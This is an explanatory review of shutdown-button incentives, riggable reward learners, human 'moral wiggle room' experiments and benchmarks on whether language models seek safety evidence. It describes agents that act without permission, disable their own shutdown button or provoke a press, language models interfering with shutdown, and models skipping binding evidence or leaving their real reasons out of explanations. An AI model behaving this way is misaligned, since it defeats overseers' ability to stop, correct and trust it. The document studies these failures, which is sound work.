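The best policy is for the assistant to run legacy code immediately and to wait only if the code is modern. The user, who knows this policy, can then infer from the request that the code is modern. They refuse on version 1.0, which avoids the crash, and agree on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to

$$\frac{3 - 1 + 0 + 5}{4} = \frac{7}{4}.$$

The assistant acts without permission half the time, and on version 2.0 it runs code that the user would have stopped if they had known its type. It does this because its requests for permission don't include the type of code. If it also asked about legacy code, a user with version 1.0 would refuse for fear of a crash and lose the 3 points.

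Communication would solve this particular problem. If the assistant could tell the user the type of code, the user could make the right choice in all four cases, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always wait. If the user could tell the assistant the version instead, the assistant could reach the same average without ever waiting. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always waiting is one of the best policies when the assistant can communicate everything it observes, and that never waiting is one of the best when the user can communicate everything they observe.

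Letting an assistant send more messages can make it defer less when communication is still limited. For any number of messages that the assistant can already send, Garber and colleagues construct a game in which one extra message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. The extra message never lowers the expected payoff. It lets the assistant and the human choose better when to run the code, but those better choices may require the assistant to act alone in some cases.

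Giving the user more information can have the same effect. In a second version of the game, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal odds, and the code is one of two types:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version, the assistant does best by always asking, and its average payoff is 1. If the user can see the whole number, always asking raises the average to 7/6, but running code A without asking and asking only about code B raises it to 4/3. A user who sees the whole number refuses every request on version 1.0 and approves every request on the other two, so running code A without asking gains the assistant the 1 point that the user would have turned down on version 1.0.

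In this example, a user who draws no conclusions from being asked makes the same choices as one who does, so giving such a user better information can also make the assistant wait less. Garber and colleagues find that better information for such a user can even lower the payoff, which would give the assistant a reason to keep that user less informed.

If the payoff includes everything the user cares about, an assistant that bypasses the user in these games is serving them well. Garber and colleagues worry about payoffs that leave something out, and they don't know whether examples like theirs arise often in practice. Still, the examples show that a shared goal and a rational user don't guarantee deference. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that under certain conditions a reward learner of this kind will stop when it should. These conditions include the agent knowing everything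 the person has observed and the person never asking for an unneeded shutdown.

### A stop button with two objectives

In all of these games, an agent may skip the question because the answer would be unreliable, hard to get or useless, but asking never changes the value of the action. With a stop button, designers can easily create an agent for which asking does change that value.

Soares and colleagues start from a natural design in which the agent acts, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. One utility function scores the agent on its ordinary work if they haven't pressed the button, and a second rewards it for shutting down if they have. Each function produces the intended behaviour in its own case, so an agent that sees the button pressed will shut down.

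The design is also a riggable learning process. If someone presses the button, the shutdown function is correct with probability 1, and otherwise the work function is. The default reward is therefore the work function, and the agent changes its expected reward function whenever it changes the chance of a press.

Suppose that working is worth 10 points under the work function and stopping is worth 1 point under the shutdown function. To keep the case simple, suppose also that the programmers tell the agent to stop only if it asks, and that it expects them to do so with probability $s$. Asking is then worth

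$$10(1-s) + 1\cdot s = 10 - 9s,$$

and silence is worth 10. Asking costs nothing, but the agent never does it if there is any chance of hearing "stop".

This is the child's problem with a worse default. Working replaces banking, stopping replaces medicine, and the default puts all its weight on the more rewarding function. The child had some reason to ask because its default weighted the two functions equally. Here the default is already at the highest point of the curve, so no answer could improve on it. At $s = 1/2$, learning the answer adds half a point to the agent's score, but asking also gives up the default, which scores 5 points more than the forecast. Asking therefore lowers the agent's score by 4.5 points.

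Programmers can usually press the shutdown button without being asked, which gives the agent a reason to interfere. If the agent gets 10 points when the button isn't pressed and 1 point when it is, and the chance of a press is 0.2, leaving the button alone is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 1 = 8.2$ points. If the agent would lose only 1 point by disabling the button, it disables it and gets 9 points for certain. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent will give up some reward to make a press less likely whenever the reward for shutting down is low enough, which in this example means below 5 points.

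Too high a reward for shutting down causes the opposite problem, where the agent tries to get itself shut down. If shutting down were worth 12 points, the agent would prefer a guaranteed button press to any amount of work. An agent that couldn't reach the button itself might do something harmful to make the programmers press it. In Carey's game, a large reward for shutting down similarly makes the working robots shut down along with the faulty one, so nobody benefits from them.

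If the shutdown reward is between 5 and 10 points, the agent in this example neither prevents a press nor causes one. But the safe range depends on how many points the agent loses by disabling the button. If it loses only a tenth of a point, the lower limit rises to 9.5, and as the loss falls to zero, the only safe reward is exactly 10. If the agent then finds a way to earn 20 points by working, a shutdown reward of 10 is too low. The idea behind utility indifference is to keep the shutdown reward equal to the value of working as circumstances change.

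Soares and colleagues also consider adding penalties for blocking the button or deceiving the programmers. They expect an agent that still gains by avoiding shutdown to look for methods that the penalties don't cover. They argue that designers should instead aim for an agent that has no incentive to look for them.

### When the wish to stop is a fixed fact

The same numbers give a different result if the right reward function depends on what the programmers want, whether or not they say it. Let $s$ now be the probability that they want the agent to stop. Working when they want it to stop is worth nothing, and so is stopping when they want it to work. An agent that doesn't ask expects $10(1-s)$ from working and $s$ from stopping, and chooses the option with the higher value. Asking is still worth $10 - 9s$.

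| Chance of "stop" | Asking | Silence, scored on work until told to stop | Silence, wish is a fixed fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 1.45 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The agent in the last column never does worse by asking. If it is certain that the programmers want it to stop, it stops without being told. The agent in the third column would keep working and credit itself with 10 points, although it would have earned nothing if scored by what the programmers actually wanted.

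An agent designed to treat the wish as a fixed fact could still be too confident, misread the programmers or decide that asking isn't worth it. But signs that the programmers are unhappy affect it differently from an agent that is scored on its work until told to stop. As its doubt grows, the first agent becomes more willing to ask, until it is sure enough to stop on its own. The second gains $9s$ points by avoiding the question, so the more likely it is that someone wants it to stop, the more it would give up to avoid being told.

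Some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, but that behaviour alone doesn't show whether the cause was a riggable reward, misplaced confidence or something else.

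## How people avoid learning whom they would harm

People also turn down free information when the answer might oblige them to give something up. Economists study this with the dictator game, an experiment in which one participant, the dictator, decides how much money they and another participant, the recipient, get. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, added a button that showed dictators, for free, how each option would affect the recipient. Many dictators did not press it and took the option that paid them more. The title refers to the freedom to act selfishly that people get from not knowing how their choice affects others.

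### The game with a hidden payoff

In the baseline version, the dictator knows both players' payoffs and chooses between two options. Under option A, the dictator gets \$6 and the recipient \$1. Under option B, both get \$5. In this version, 74 percent of dictators chose B, giving up \$1 so that a stranger could have \$4 more.

In the hidden-information version, dictators saw only their own payoffs, which were the same as before. The recipient's payoffs depended on which of two equally likely cases applied:

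| | Interests conflict | Interests align |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Dictator \$6, recipient \$1 | Dictator \$6, recipient \$5 |
| Option B | Dictator \$5, recipient \$5 | Dictator \$5, recipient \$1 |

Dictators who clicked the button learned which case they were in before they chose. Nobody else would find out whether they had clicked.

According to Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, 44 percent of dictators did not click, and 86 percent of those chose A. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, give the share who chose A in each case:

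| | Did not click | Clicked | All dictators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | 100% | 25% | 63% |
| Interests align | 67% | 90% | 81% |

When interests conflicted, only 37 percent chose B, half the share in the baseline. These percentages are all consistent with a group of 32 dictators, 16 in each case, so some represent fewer than ten people.

For a dictator who cares only about how much each person gets, the button is a free question about a fixed fact, so Good's theorem applies. Suppose the dictator values each of the recipient's dollars at $w$ of their own. When interests conflict, B is worth $5+5w$ and A is worth $6+w$, so the dictator prefers B if $w$ is above 1/4. Without a click, A is worth $6+3w$, because the recipient gets \$3 on average. Clicking and then choosing the better option is worth $5.5+5w$, which is more whenever $w$ is above 1/4. A dictator with a lower $w$ takes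 A either way, so clicking makes no difference to them. So only the dictators who would choose A in the baseline, roughly a quarter, should have been willing to skip the click, but 44 percent skipped it.

Dana and colleagues concluded that many people choose fairly in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, either to themselves or to others.

### How large and how stable the effect is

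Larson and Capra tested more mundane reasons for not clicking. A click takes a little effort and delays the payment, and people tend to judge a harmful omission less harshly than a harmful act. They replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the recipient's payoffs and one that didn't, so both choices took the same effort and time. They also paid people in cash through envelopes, so even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what.

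They recruited 54 students and made half of them dictators. When the payoffs were hidden, 53 percent of dictators chose the folder that left them hidden, and all of those chose A. The share who chose B fell from 78 percent in the baseline to 22 percent when the payoffs were hidden and interests conflicted. Among dictators who looked and found a conflict, 60 percent still chose A, compared with 25 percent in the original experiment, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

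Many larger experiments followed. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from 6,531 participants. Forty percent avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others. When people could avoid this information, altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when they were given it. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, the researchers add that about 40 percent of people sought the information in order to do more good.

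Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, looked at 14 published studies that used the original game or a close variant. In total, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45 percent) stayed ignorant, almost exactly the original rate. But generosity fell by 37 points in the original experiment, more than twice the average drop in the meta-analysis.

The share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 percent across the 14 studies, and much of the variation seems to come from how experimenters present the choice. *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014) varied what happened if a dictator did nothing. When dictators had to click to become informed, 45 percent stayed ignorant. That fell to 25 percent when they had to click either way, and to 3 percent when they had to click to stay ignorant.

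Screen layout can also affect whether people choose to look. Hua (2025), in *I Didn't Know Either*, cites an experiment in which about 70 percent of dictators stayed ignorant when the button to look was on the same screen as the two options. About 30 percent did when they decided on one screen whether to look and chose an option on a later one. But Grossman and Hua note that the rate was nearly the same with either layout in Grossman's 2014 experiment.

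Some attempts to reproduce the effect have failed. *Strategic Ignorance with Third-Party Information Provision* (2023), a plan for a new experiment, describes an earlier one in which the recipient was a charity and 78 percent of dictators looked. They were no more selfish than dictators who had the information from the start. The researchers planning the new experiment had run their own version in 2022, with 116 pairs of participants. Selfish choices were more common when the payoffs were hidden, but not significantly so ($p = 0.148$). About half of the recruits dropped out before that experiment began, which may have affected the result.

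In *Inconvenient Truths* (van der Weele, 2014), dictators were also more likely to stay ignorant when the fair option cost them more, but the size of the recipient's possible benefit had little effect. People who weigh their own loss against the recipient's gain should respond to both.

Hua told dictators that 10, 30 or 70 percent of participants in earlier experiments had stayed ignorant. Dictators were more likely to look when told that most others had looked, and less likely when told that ignorance was common. Hua found no sign that dictators had distorted their beliefs about other people to excuse themselves. In *Belief Elicitation as Behavioral Design* (2025), Hua estimates that merely asking dictators to predict other people's behaviour might also lower ignorance, from 62 to 32 percent, though this estimate comes from comparing separate studies.

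In *First Show Me the Money* (2017), a preliminary draft, Moradi and Nesterov varied the order in which dictators saw the payoffs. When dictators saw their own payoffs first, as in the original game, 66 percent chose to see the recipient's. When they had to decide before seeing their own, 85 percent did, and selfish choices fell from 58 to 33 percent (25 percent in the draft's abstract). The order should not have mattered to dictators who planned ahead, because they would have known in both versions that one option would pay them 1 euro more. In a later version, *Moral Wiggle Room Reverted* (2018), Moradi and Nesterov favour an explanation based on attention, but its abstract describes the opposite effect of timing, so the evidence for either direction is weak.

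In another version of the game in the 2017 draft, dictators knew the recipient's payoffs and could choose whether to see their own. About three in ten didn't look, and at least 80 percent of those chose the generous option. Some people apparently stay ignorant to protect themselves from temptation, like the smoker who would rather not learn how little harm a cigarette does.

People also avoid such information outside the laboratory. Epperson and Gerster, in *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, found that ignorance about farming practices increased consumption of meat from intensive farms, both in an experiment and in university canteens. People who preferred to avoid the free evidence reacted especially strongly when they received it, so they weren't avoiding it out of indifference. But their reaction disappeared within two weeks.

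### Protecting a self-image

People may stay ignorant to avoid appearing unfair to someone, most obviously the experimenter. But dictators still avoided the information when Larson and Capra removed the experimenter as an observer, so dictators may be trying to avoid appearing unfair to themselves.

*Objective and Subjective Compliance* (Spiekermann and Weiss, 2016) summarises a formal model of this idea by Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele. In the model, a person cares about their own money, to some extent about other people's, and about seeing themselves as altruistic. They judge their own character by what they do. Refusing to help is stronger evidence of selfishness if they know that help would have made a difference than if they know only that it might have. A mildly altruistic person can therefore protect their self-image by not finding out whether help would make a difference,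 even if they would have helped had they known it would.

This requires a person to have two selves. One knows the person's motives and makes the choice, and the other, perhaps a later self with a poor memory, has to infer the motives from the choice. The mathematics is the same if the observer is another person. In experiments that tested the model, some participants were willing to pay to stay ignorant.

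Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, measured how much of the avoidance could be due to concern for self-image. In six studies with 6,421 participants, they compared the usual game with a version in which the dictator's payoff went to a third person. Dictators in that version gain nothing by being unfair, so those who want to feel fair can look at the information and then choose the fair option. Concern for their image therefore gives them no reason to avoid the information.

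In the usual game, 62 to 73 percent of dictators avoided the information, but 41 to 56 percent of those with no money at stake avoided it too. Exley and Kessler therefore attribute only 14 to 34 percent of the avoidance to image concerns, depending on the study. In most of their studies, simply comparing the share who avoided the information with the share who chose selfishly when informed would have given an estimate about twice as high.

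### Not paying attention

Much of the remaining avoidance looks like inattention, laziness or confusion. In another version of Exley and Kessler's game, dictators received both payoffs themselves, so they had no one to be unfair to. They could expect 90 cents if they chose A without looking, and \$1.05 if they clicked to look first and picked the better option. Even so, 55 percent didn't look.

When Exley and Kessler made dictators in the usual game first decide whether to look and then choose an option, avoidance fell from 65 to 21 percent. This supports the idea that many people skip the button without thinking, and it may explain much of what Grossman found when he changed the default. But people care about the payoffs when they see them. When dictators knew that A was better for both people, 97 percent chose it.

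Exley and Kessler point out that someone who overlooks the button may be pleasantly surprised to find that they can take the larger payoff without knowing whether it hurts anyone. Their selfish choice then depends on ignorance they didn't plan. The 40 percent average in the meta-analysis therefore probably includes many people who never decided to avoid finding out.

### Norms that ask less of people who do not know

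Spiekermann and Weiss explain this avoidance without assuming an audience or a second self. They distinguish two ways of following a norm of the form "if X is the case, do Y". An objective complier wants to do whatever the facts require, while a subjective complier wants to do whatever their beliefs require. The two behave the same way when they know the facts but differently when they are unsure.

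In the hidden-payoff game, suppose breaking a norm against hurting the recipient causes a dictator as much discomfort as losing \$4. A dictator who clicks and finds that interests conflict chooses B and gets \$5, since A would be worth only \$6 − \$4 = \$2. One who finds that interests align chooses A and gets \$6. Clicking is therefore worth \$5.50 on average to either kind of complier.

For an objective complier, choosing A without clicking is wrong half the time, so it is worth $6-2=4$ points. Clicking raises this by 1.5 points, to 5.5. If the discomfort mattered less to them than the \$1 they save by choosing A, they would choose A whatever they learned and would be indifferent to clicking. A subjective complier may follow a norm that forbids only harm they know about. Choosing A without clicking doesn't violate that norm, so it is worth 6 points to them, and clicking would lose them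 half a point.

That half point is half the price of choosing B. It would be the same if the discomfort were worth \$2 or \$40, because this dictator never breaks the norm and so never feels it. If the fair option cost \$3 instead of \$1, the dictator would gain 1.5 points by staying ignorant. If something else, such as curiosity, draws people towards looking, this matches van der Weele's finding that the price of fairness affects whether people stay ignorant and the recipient's benefit hardly does.

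The model also predicts that people will seek out some information. Spiekermann and Weiss argue that most norms are coarse. A coarse norm requires one thing of people who know the facts and another of people who are unsure, but it doesn't distinguish between a 60 percent belief and a 70 percent one. Other people can't observe such small differences, so they can't enforce a norm that depends on them. A subjective complier with a coarse norm looks for evidence that might lower the requirement and avoids evidence that might raise it. Earlier experiments had offered only evidence that could raise it, which made ignorance itself look attractive.

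Spiekermann and Weiss tested this prediction with 48 dictators, who each had up to 20 euros to share with a recipient. Some recipients had done well in a quiz and others badly. In a separate survey, people most often said a dictator should give 10 euros to a high performer and 5 to a low performer. Before learning whom they would be paired with, the dictators committed to an amount for each type. If a dictator remained unsure of the recipient's type, the recipient would get the average of the two amounts.

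The experimenters then unexpectedly offered the dictators information. If the recipient was a low performer, one of two silver envelopes contained that information, and if the recipient was a high performer, one of two gold envelopes did. Each dictator could open up to one envelope of each colour for free. For a dictator who had promised 10 and 5 euros, opening a silver envelope had a one in four chance of saving them 2.50 euros, and opening a gold one had the same chance of costing them 2.50.

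Of the 30 dictators who had promised more to high performers than to low performers, 43 percent opened only a silver envelope and 30 percent opened one silver and one gold. Opening only silver was about three times as common as opening only gold. Another 17 dictators had promised both types the same amount, so what they learned couldn't save them money. Most of them opened both colours, and hardly any opened only silver.

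The rule for unsure dictators works like a default reward that the designers fixed in advance. If a dictator opens a silver envelope and finds nothing, the probability that the recipient is a low performer falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the gift were adjusted to match this probability, it would rise from 7.50 to about 8.33 euros, and the average promised gift would be 7.50 whether or not the dictator opened the envelope. But the rule keeps the gift at 7.50 when the dictator finds nothing, so opening the envelope lowers the average to about 6.88. The dictator's expected obligation therefore depends on which evidence they collect, which violates Armstrong's conservation condition.

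This is good evidence that people will take advantage of such a rule when they have one, and it counts against the idea that people value ignorance for its own sake. It doesn't show that ordinary norms work this way, because the experimenters wrote the rule, and Spiekermann and Weiss say they did not design the experiment to find out how common coarse norms are. It also doesn't rule out self-image as a motive, since someone who wants to feel generous might also be glad to learn that the recipient deserves little.

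Exley and Kessler's comparison doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. When the dictator's payoff goes to someone else, following a norm costs the dictator nothing, so a subjective complier has no reason to avoid the information. The 14 to 34 percent they attribute to image concerns could therefore include people who were following a lenient norm.

### Which explanation fits a reward learner

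An objective complier is like a learner with a fixed reward. Spiekermann and Weiss prove that such a person collects every free signal, and they give the same reason as Good.

A subjective complier with a coarse norm is like a riggable learner. In the hidden-payoff game, one reward function applies if interests conflict, giving 2 points for A and 5 for B. The other applies if interests align, giving 6 points for A and 1 for B. An even mixture of the two is worth at most 4 points, while clicking to learn which one applies is worth 5.5. But if the dictator doesn't click, only the second function applies under the lenient norm, so choosing A is worth 6. Clicking therefore gains 1.5 points from learning but gives up a default worth 2 points more than the mixture, for a net loss of half a point. The agent with a stop button had the same kind of default.

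The three explanations compare with the learner as follows:

| | Why not knowing helps | Needs an observer | Evidence sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-image | A selfish choice reveals less about the person | Yes, possibly a later self | Evidence that makes the person look better |
| Inattention | It saves effort, if the person considers it at all | No | None in particular |
| Norm that depends on beliefs | The norm requires less of someone who is unsure | No | Evidence that may lower the requirement |
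| Riggable reward learner | The default pays more than the expected answer | No | Answers that lead to an easier reward function |

The self-image explanation doesn't apply to a reward learner, which has no self-image to protect, feels no guilt, and isn't scored on what an observer would infer from its choices. Armstrong's comparison with plausible deniability therefore describes the learner's behaviour better than its reasons. Inattention doesn't apply to the learner in the theory either, because that learner calculates the value of every question before deciding whether to ask it.

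The norm-based explanation does apply to an agent that learns its reward. It requires only that what the agent should do depends on what it has learned, and that the rule for an agent that has learned nothing is favourable. Both are true of the learner. The agent doesn't need feelings, because the model represents discomfort as a number subtracted from the person's payoff, and a designer could write the same number into a reward function.

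The explanation also accounts for the questions a learner is eager to ask. The dictators who opened only a silver envelope made much the same choice as the simulated child who asked the parent certain to say "banker", although the dictators could not be sure what they would find.

In an older model by Rabin (1995), people who treat morality as a constraint on pursuing their own interests, rather than as something they want for its own sake, gather, avoid and interpret evidence in ways that loosen the constraint. Their incentive is much like the learner's, but their underlying goal, self-interest, stays the same whatever they learn. The learner has no such goal behind its reward functions. If it hears "doctor", it wants to become a doctor and has no remaining wish to be a banker.

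People are less consistent after they get an answer. A quarter of the original dictators who clicked and found a conflict still took the extra dollar, as did more than half of those in Larson and Capra's study. Spiekermann and Weiss allow for this by letting people weigh discomfort against money, so that a norm influences their behaviour without determining it.

Their model also differs from a reward learner in how it handles uncertainty. If the fair gift changes smoothly with the dictator's belief, so that the conservation condition holds, a reward learner would be willing to ask, but Spiekermann and Weiss show that a subjective complier avoids both kinds of evidence. Someone who owes either 5 or 10 euros, with equal probability, satisfies this norm completely by giving 7.50. A person who dislikes risk would rather give a certain 7.50 than find out and face a gamble between 5 and 10. The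 person is judged by the average of the two requirements, whereas a reward learner averages its scores under the two reward functions. If each function penalised any gift other than the right one, giving 7.50 would lose the learner points under both, so it would gain by finding out which one applied.

People may also feel that they ought to look. Spiekermann argues that people are obliged to get evidence that would help them act better if they can get it easily, and this may be why some subjective compliers click. A reward learner has no such obligation unless its designers include one in the score.

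The 40 percent average among people is a poor guide to how often a reward learner would avoid a question, because it combines people who follow different norms, pay different amounts of attention and see different screens. A learner that plans perfectly would only compare the score it expects from its default with the score it expects after asking, though language models trained on human writing may be less consistent.

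## Whether language models decline evidence that would bind them

Language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up the human habit of avoiding information that would oblige them to act. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and found that they mostly didn't have this habit. All four looked at the evidence every time when doing so was free and created no duties. They skipped evidence mainly because it was expensive or the possible problem seemed minor. Only o3 often turned down free evidence because of what might follow from it.

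### A choice between looking and launching

Tafveez's benchmark, SAFE, puts a model in charge of launching an AI system, such as an emergency triage assistant or a fraud detector. In the first stage, the model either inspects some safety evidence or skips it and launches at once. If it inspects the evidence, it sees a finding in the second stage and can halt the launch, launch anyway, or launch with a partial fix. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed launch loses 150, and a halted or cancelled launch earns 0.

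Each scenario gives the rate at which such inspections find a problem (10, 40 or 70 percent) and the severity of past problems, which has four levels, from a mislabelled setting that affects nobody to bias against a protected group. The penalty for inspecting is 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. In a fifth condition, inspecting may instead trigger a mandatory review that cancels the project. The evidence is a report on offer, a report that may exist in the files, or a pile of background records. With five industries, this gives $5 \times 3 \times 4 \times 5 \times 3 = 900$ scenarios, and each model went through every one five times.

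The table shows how often the models inspected when the report was on offer.

| Model | Overall | Negligible problem | Most serious problem | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% | near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

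Severity had the largest effect on how often the models inspected. Inspection also fell as the price rose, except for Opus, which kept inspecting at almost any price. The stated probability mattered much less and changed no model's inspection rate by more than 21 percentage points.

Models that inspected usually acted on what they found, so a serious finding could be expected to stop their launch. When the finding called for a halt, o3 halted 88 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 almost 94 percent, and both Claude models every time.

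### When skipping is plain cost-benefit reasoning

The scenarios don't say how likely an undiscovered problem is to make a launch fail. Suppose it always does, and that a model which finds a problem halts. Let $q$ be the chance of a problem and $c$ the price of inspecting. Then

$$\text{skip} = 100(1-q) - 150q, \qquad \text{inspect} = 100(1-q) - c.$$

The difference is $150q - c$, so before any deduction an inspection is worth 150 points times the chance of a problem, which is 15 points at 10 percent, 60 at 40 percent and 105 at 70 percent. When the chance is 10 percent, a model that maximises points should decline an inspection that deducts 30 or 60 points. At 40 percent, it should accept one that deducts up to 30 points and be indifferent at 60. At 70 percent, it should accept the inspection at any of the listed deductions.

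The assumption is clearly wrong for a mislabelled setting that affects nobody. If $f$ is the chance that an undiscovered problem sinks the launch, launching with the problem is worth $100 - 250f$ and halting is worth 0. A free inspection is then worth

$$q \max(250f - 100,\; 0).$$

When $f$ is 0.4 or less, the model should launch no matter what it finds, so the evidence has no value to it. This gives a model a good reason to respond to severity, even though severity does not appear in the payoffs.

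Suppose, roughly, that problems at the two higher severity levels always sink the launch and those at the two lower levels never do. Across the four numeric prices, a model that maximised points would then inspect in 38 to 54 percent of scenarios, depending on how it broke ties. o3's overall rate, which also includes the mandatory-review condition, falls in that range. By this standard, the other three models inspect too often.

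Tafveez finds the weak effect of probability striking, because the models explain their choices almost entirely in terms of expected value. But under the same rough assumptions, raising the chance of a problem from 10 to 70 percent would raise the inspection rate of a perfect expected-value maximizer by only 25 points, because minor problems never justify paying, and free or cheap reports on serious ones are worth having even at 10 percent. The observed increases of 13 to 21 points for the three models below the ceiling are close to that. o3 inspected slightly less often at 70 percent than at 40 percent, which is harder to defend.

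### The price of looking and the duties of knowing

To separate the duties that knowing creates from the price of looking, Tafveez ran a second experiment with 50 scenarios. Looking through the records was either free or cost 60 points. The prompt also gave one of three rules for what would happen if the model found a concern:

- It could use the information however it liked.
- It had to address the concern before launch, which might delay or cancel the project.
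- It had to address the concern before launch, with no mention of delay or cancellation.

| Model | Free, no duty | Free, duty that may cancel the project | 60 points, no duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 18% |

The first column is consistent with Good's theorem, under which an agent should inspect evidence that is free and leaves every option open. The price alone reduced inspection for every model. The duty reduced it only for o3 and Sonnet, and most of that reduction depended on the threat of cancellation. When the prompt kept the duty but left out the threat, o3 inspected 86 percent of the time and Sonnet 96 percent.

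If the models disliked knowing in itself, or disliked the duty to fix what they found, removing the threat of cancellation should have made little difference. Tafveez therefore concludes that they mostly avoid losing points by looking and avoid threats to the launch payoff. When looking meant losing 60 points, a duty made two of the models more willing to look. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 33 percent without a duty to 55 percent with a duty and the threat of cancellation, and to 47 percent with a duty but no threat. The corresponding rates for Opus were 72, 96 and 92 percent. Mentioning duties may make inspection seem like a normal part of the procedure, though the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

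o3 is a partial exception. In a further test, Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped the evidence and changed one feature at a time. When the duty was removed, o3 inspected the evidence in 16 of 25 cases, Sonnet in 2 of 25, and GPT-5.5 in none of 23. The test included no cases from Opus. Removing the price changed at least 91 percent of the selected decisions for every model tested.

Expected value may explain even o3's avoidance. If finding a problem means cancellation, the model loses the option to launch anyway, so Good's theorem doesn't apply. A free look is then worth $q(250f - 100)$, which can be negative. For a harmless problem with a 40 percent chance of turning up, looking loses 40 points on average.

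This calculation also limits what the experiment can show about the human pattern. The lenient-norms explanation is that people avoid knowing because the duty would require a sacrifice, so a duty that required none wouldn't deter them either. o3's response to the threat of cancellation is compatible with that explanation. GPT-5.5 and Opus provide better evidence against it, because they always took the free look, even when a finding could have made them lose the launch.

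The models' own explanations support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Another language model sorted them into categories, and two human annotators agreed with its labels for the first stage more than 90 percent of the time. In at least 99 percent of the explanations for skipping, the models cited costs and benefits. None of the explanations were classified as "strategic ignorance", which meant treating not knowing as useful in itself, as in "I'd rather not know". Tafveez warns that models may leave out their real reasons, so they could have this motive without stating it.

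Models in the study sometimes left reasons out of their explanations. When the prompt mentioned a report that might exist, rather than vague background records, models reversed 48 to 80 percent of the selected decisions to skip, but only 20 to 68 percent of their new explanations mentioned the change.

Tafveez gives other limits. The second experiment deliberately included scenarios where models had inspected less before, so o3's 40 percent isn't an estimate of its general behavior. The most serious problem also differs from the others in kind, because it involves discrimination and legal exposure. Every prompt offers the evidence outright and lists the points, so the study can't show whether a model would notice on its own that it should look.

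### Failing to look or ask without a motive

Agents often fail to use information that could only help them. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In 97.5 percent of attempts at a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution, but it used the command in only 0.5 percent of attempts. Several of the factors that changed this behaviour suggest that agents ignore the solutions out of habit, rather than because using them looks like cheating. On command-line tasks, a larger reasoning budget raised the use of planted solutions from 11 to 37 percent. On software repairs, agents that also had a dedicated editing tool were less likely to use a solution they had found.

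Agents also carry on after seeing a reason to stop. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, gave 17 models pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which has a single added flaw. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5 percent of pairs. When the flaw appeared only during the task, 74 percent of the failures happened after the agent had seen it, whereas an agent that wanted to stay ignorant would have avoided seeing it. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

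Language models can fail to get the facts they need even when they have someone to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts removed, obscured or contradicted. A simulated colleague supplied a fact if the agent asked a question that targeted it. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 percent within three attempts when it had all the facts, but only 39.3 percent when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86 to 17.3 percent. The agents gained nothing by not asking, since the tasks were practically impossible without the missing facts. Claude sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

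Part of the difficulty is telling which facts matter. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this with planning tasks such as routing vehicles, in which a simulated operator knew facts missing from the records. They used a solver to calculate how much each missing fact could affect the quality of the plan, and paired important facts with similar ones that had no effect. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline affected the plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline did not.

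The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 percent of the important facts before their first plan, and 32 to 41 percent of the irrelevant facts that looked important. The strongest, GPT-6.1 Sol, planned almost perfectly when it had every fact, but when it had to ask, its first plan was unusable in 58 percent of tasks. A model that barely separates important facts from irrelevant ones would have trouble avoiding only the facts that would bind it.

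Models ask for approval when a rule plainly requires it. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a model receives a policy and a task, and can either act or ask for approval, which may be denied. The models acted without the required approval in only 2 of 600 cases. They were less accurate when the policy allowed them to act, at 73.5 percent. The possibility of denial evidently didn't deter them from asking, though a denial would not have lowered their score.

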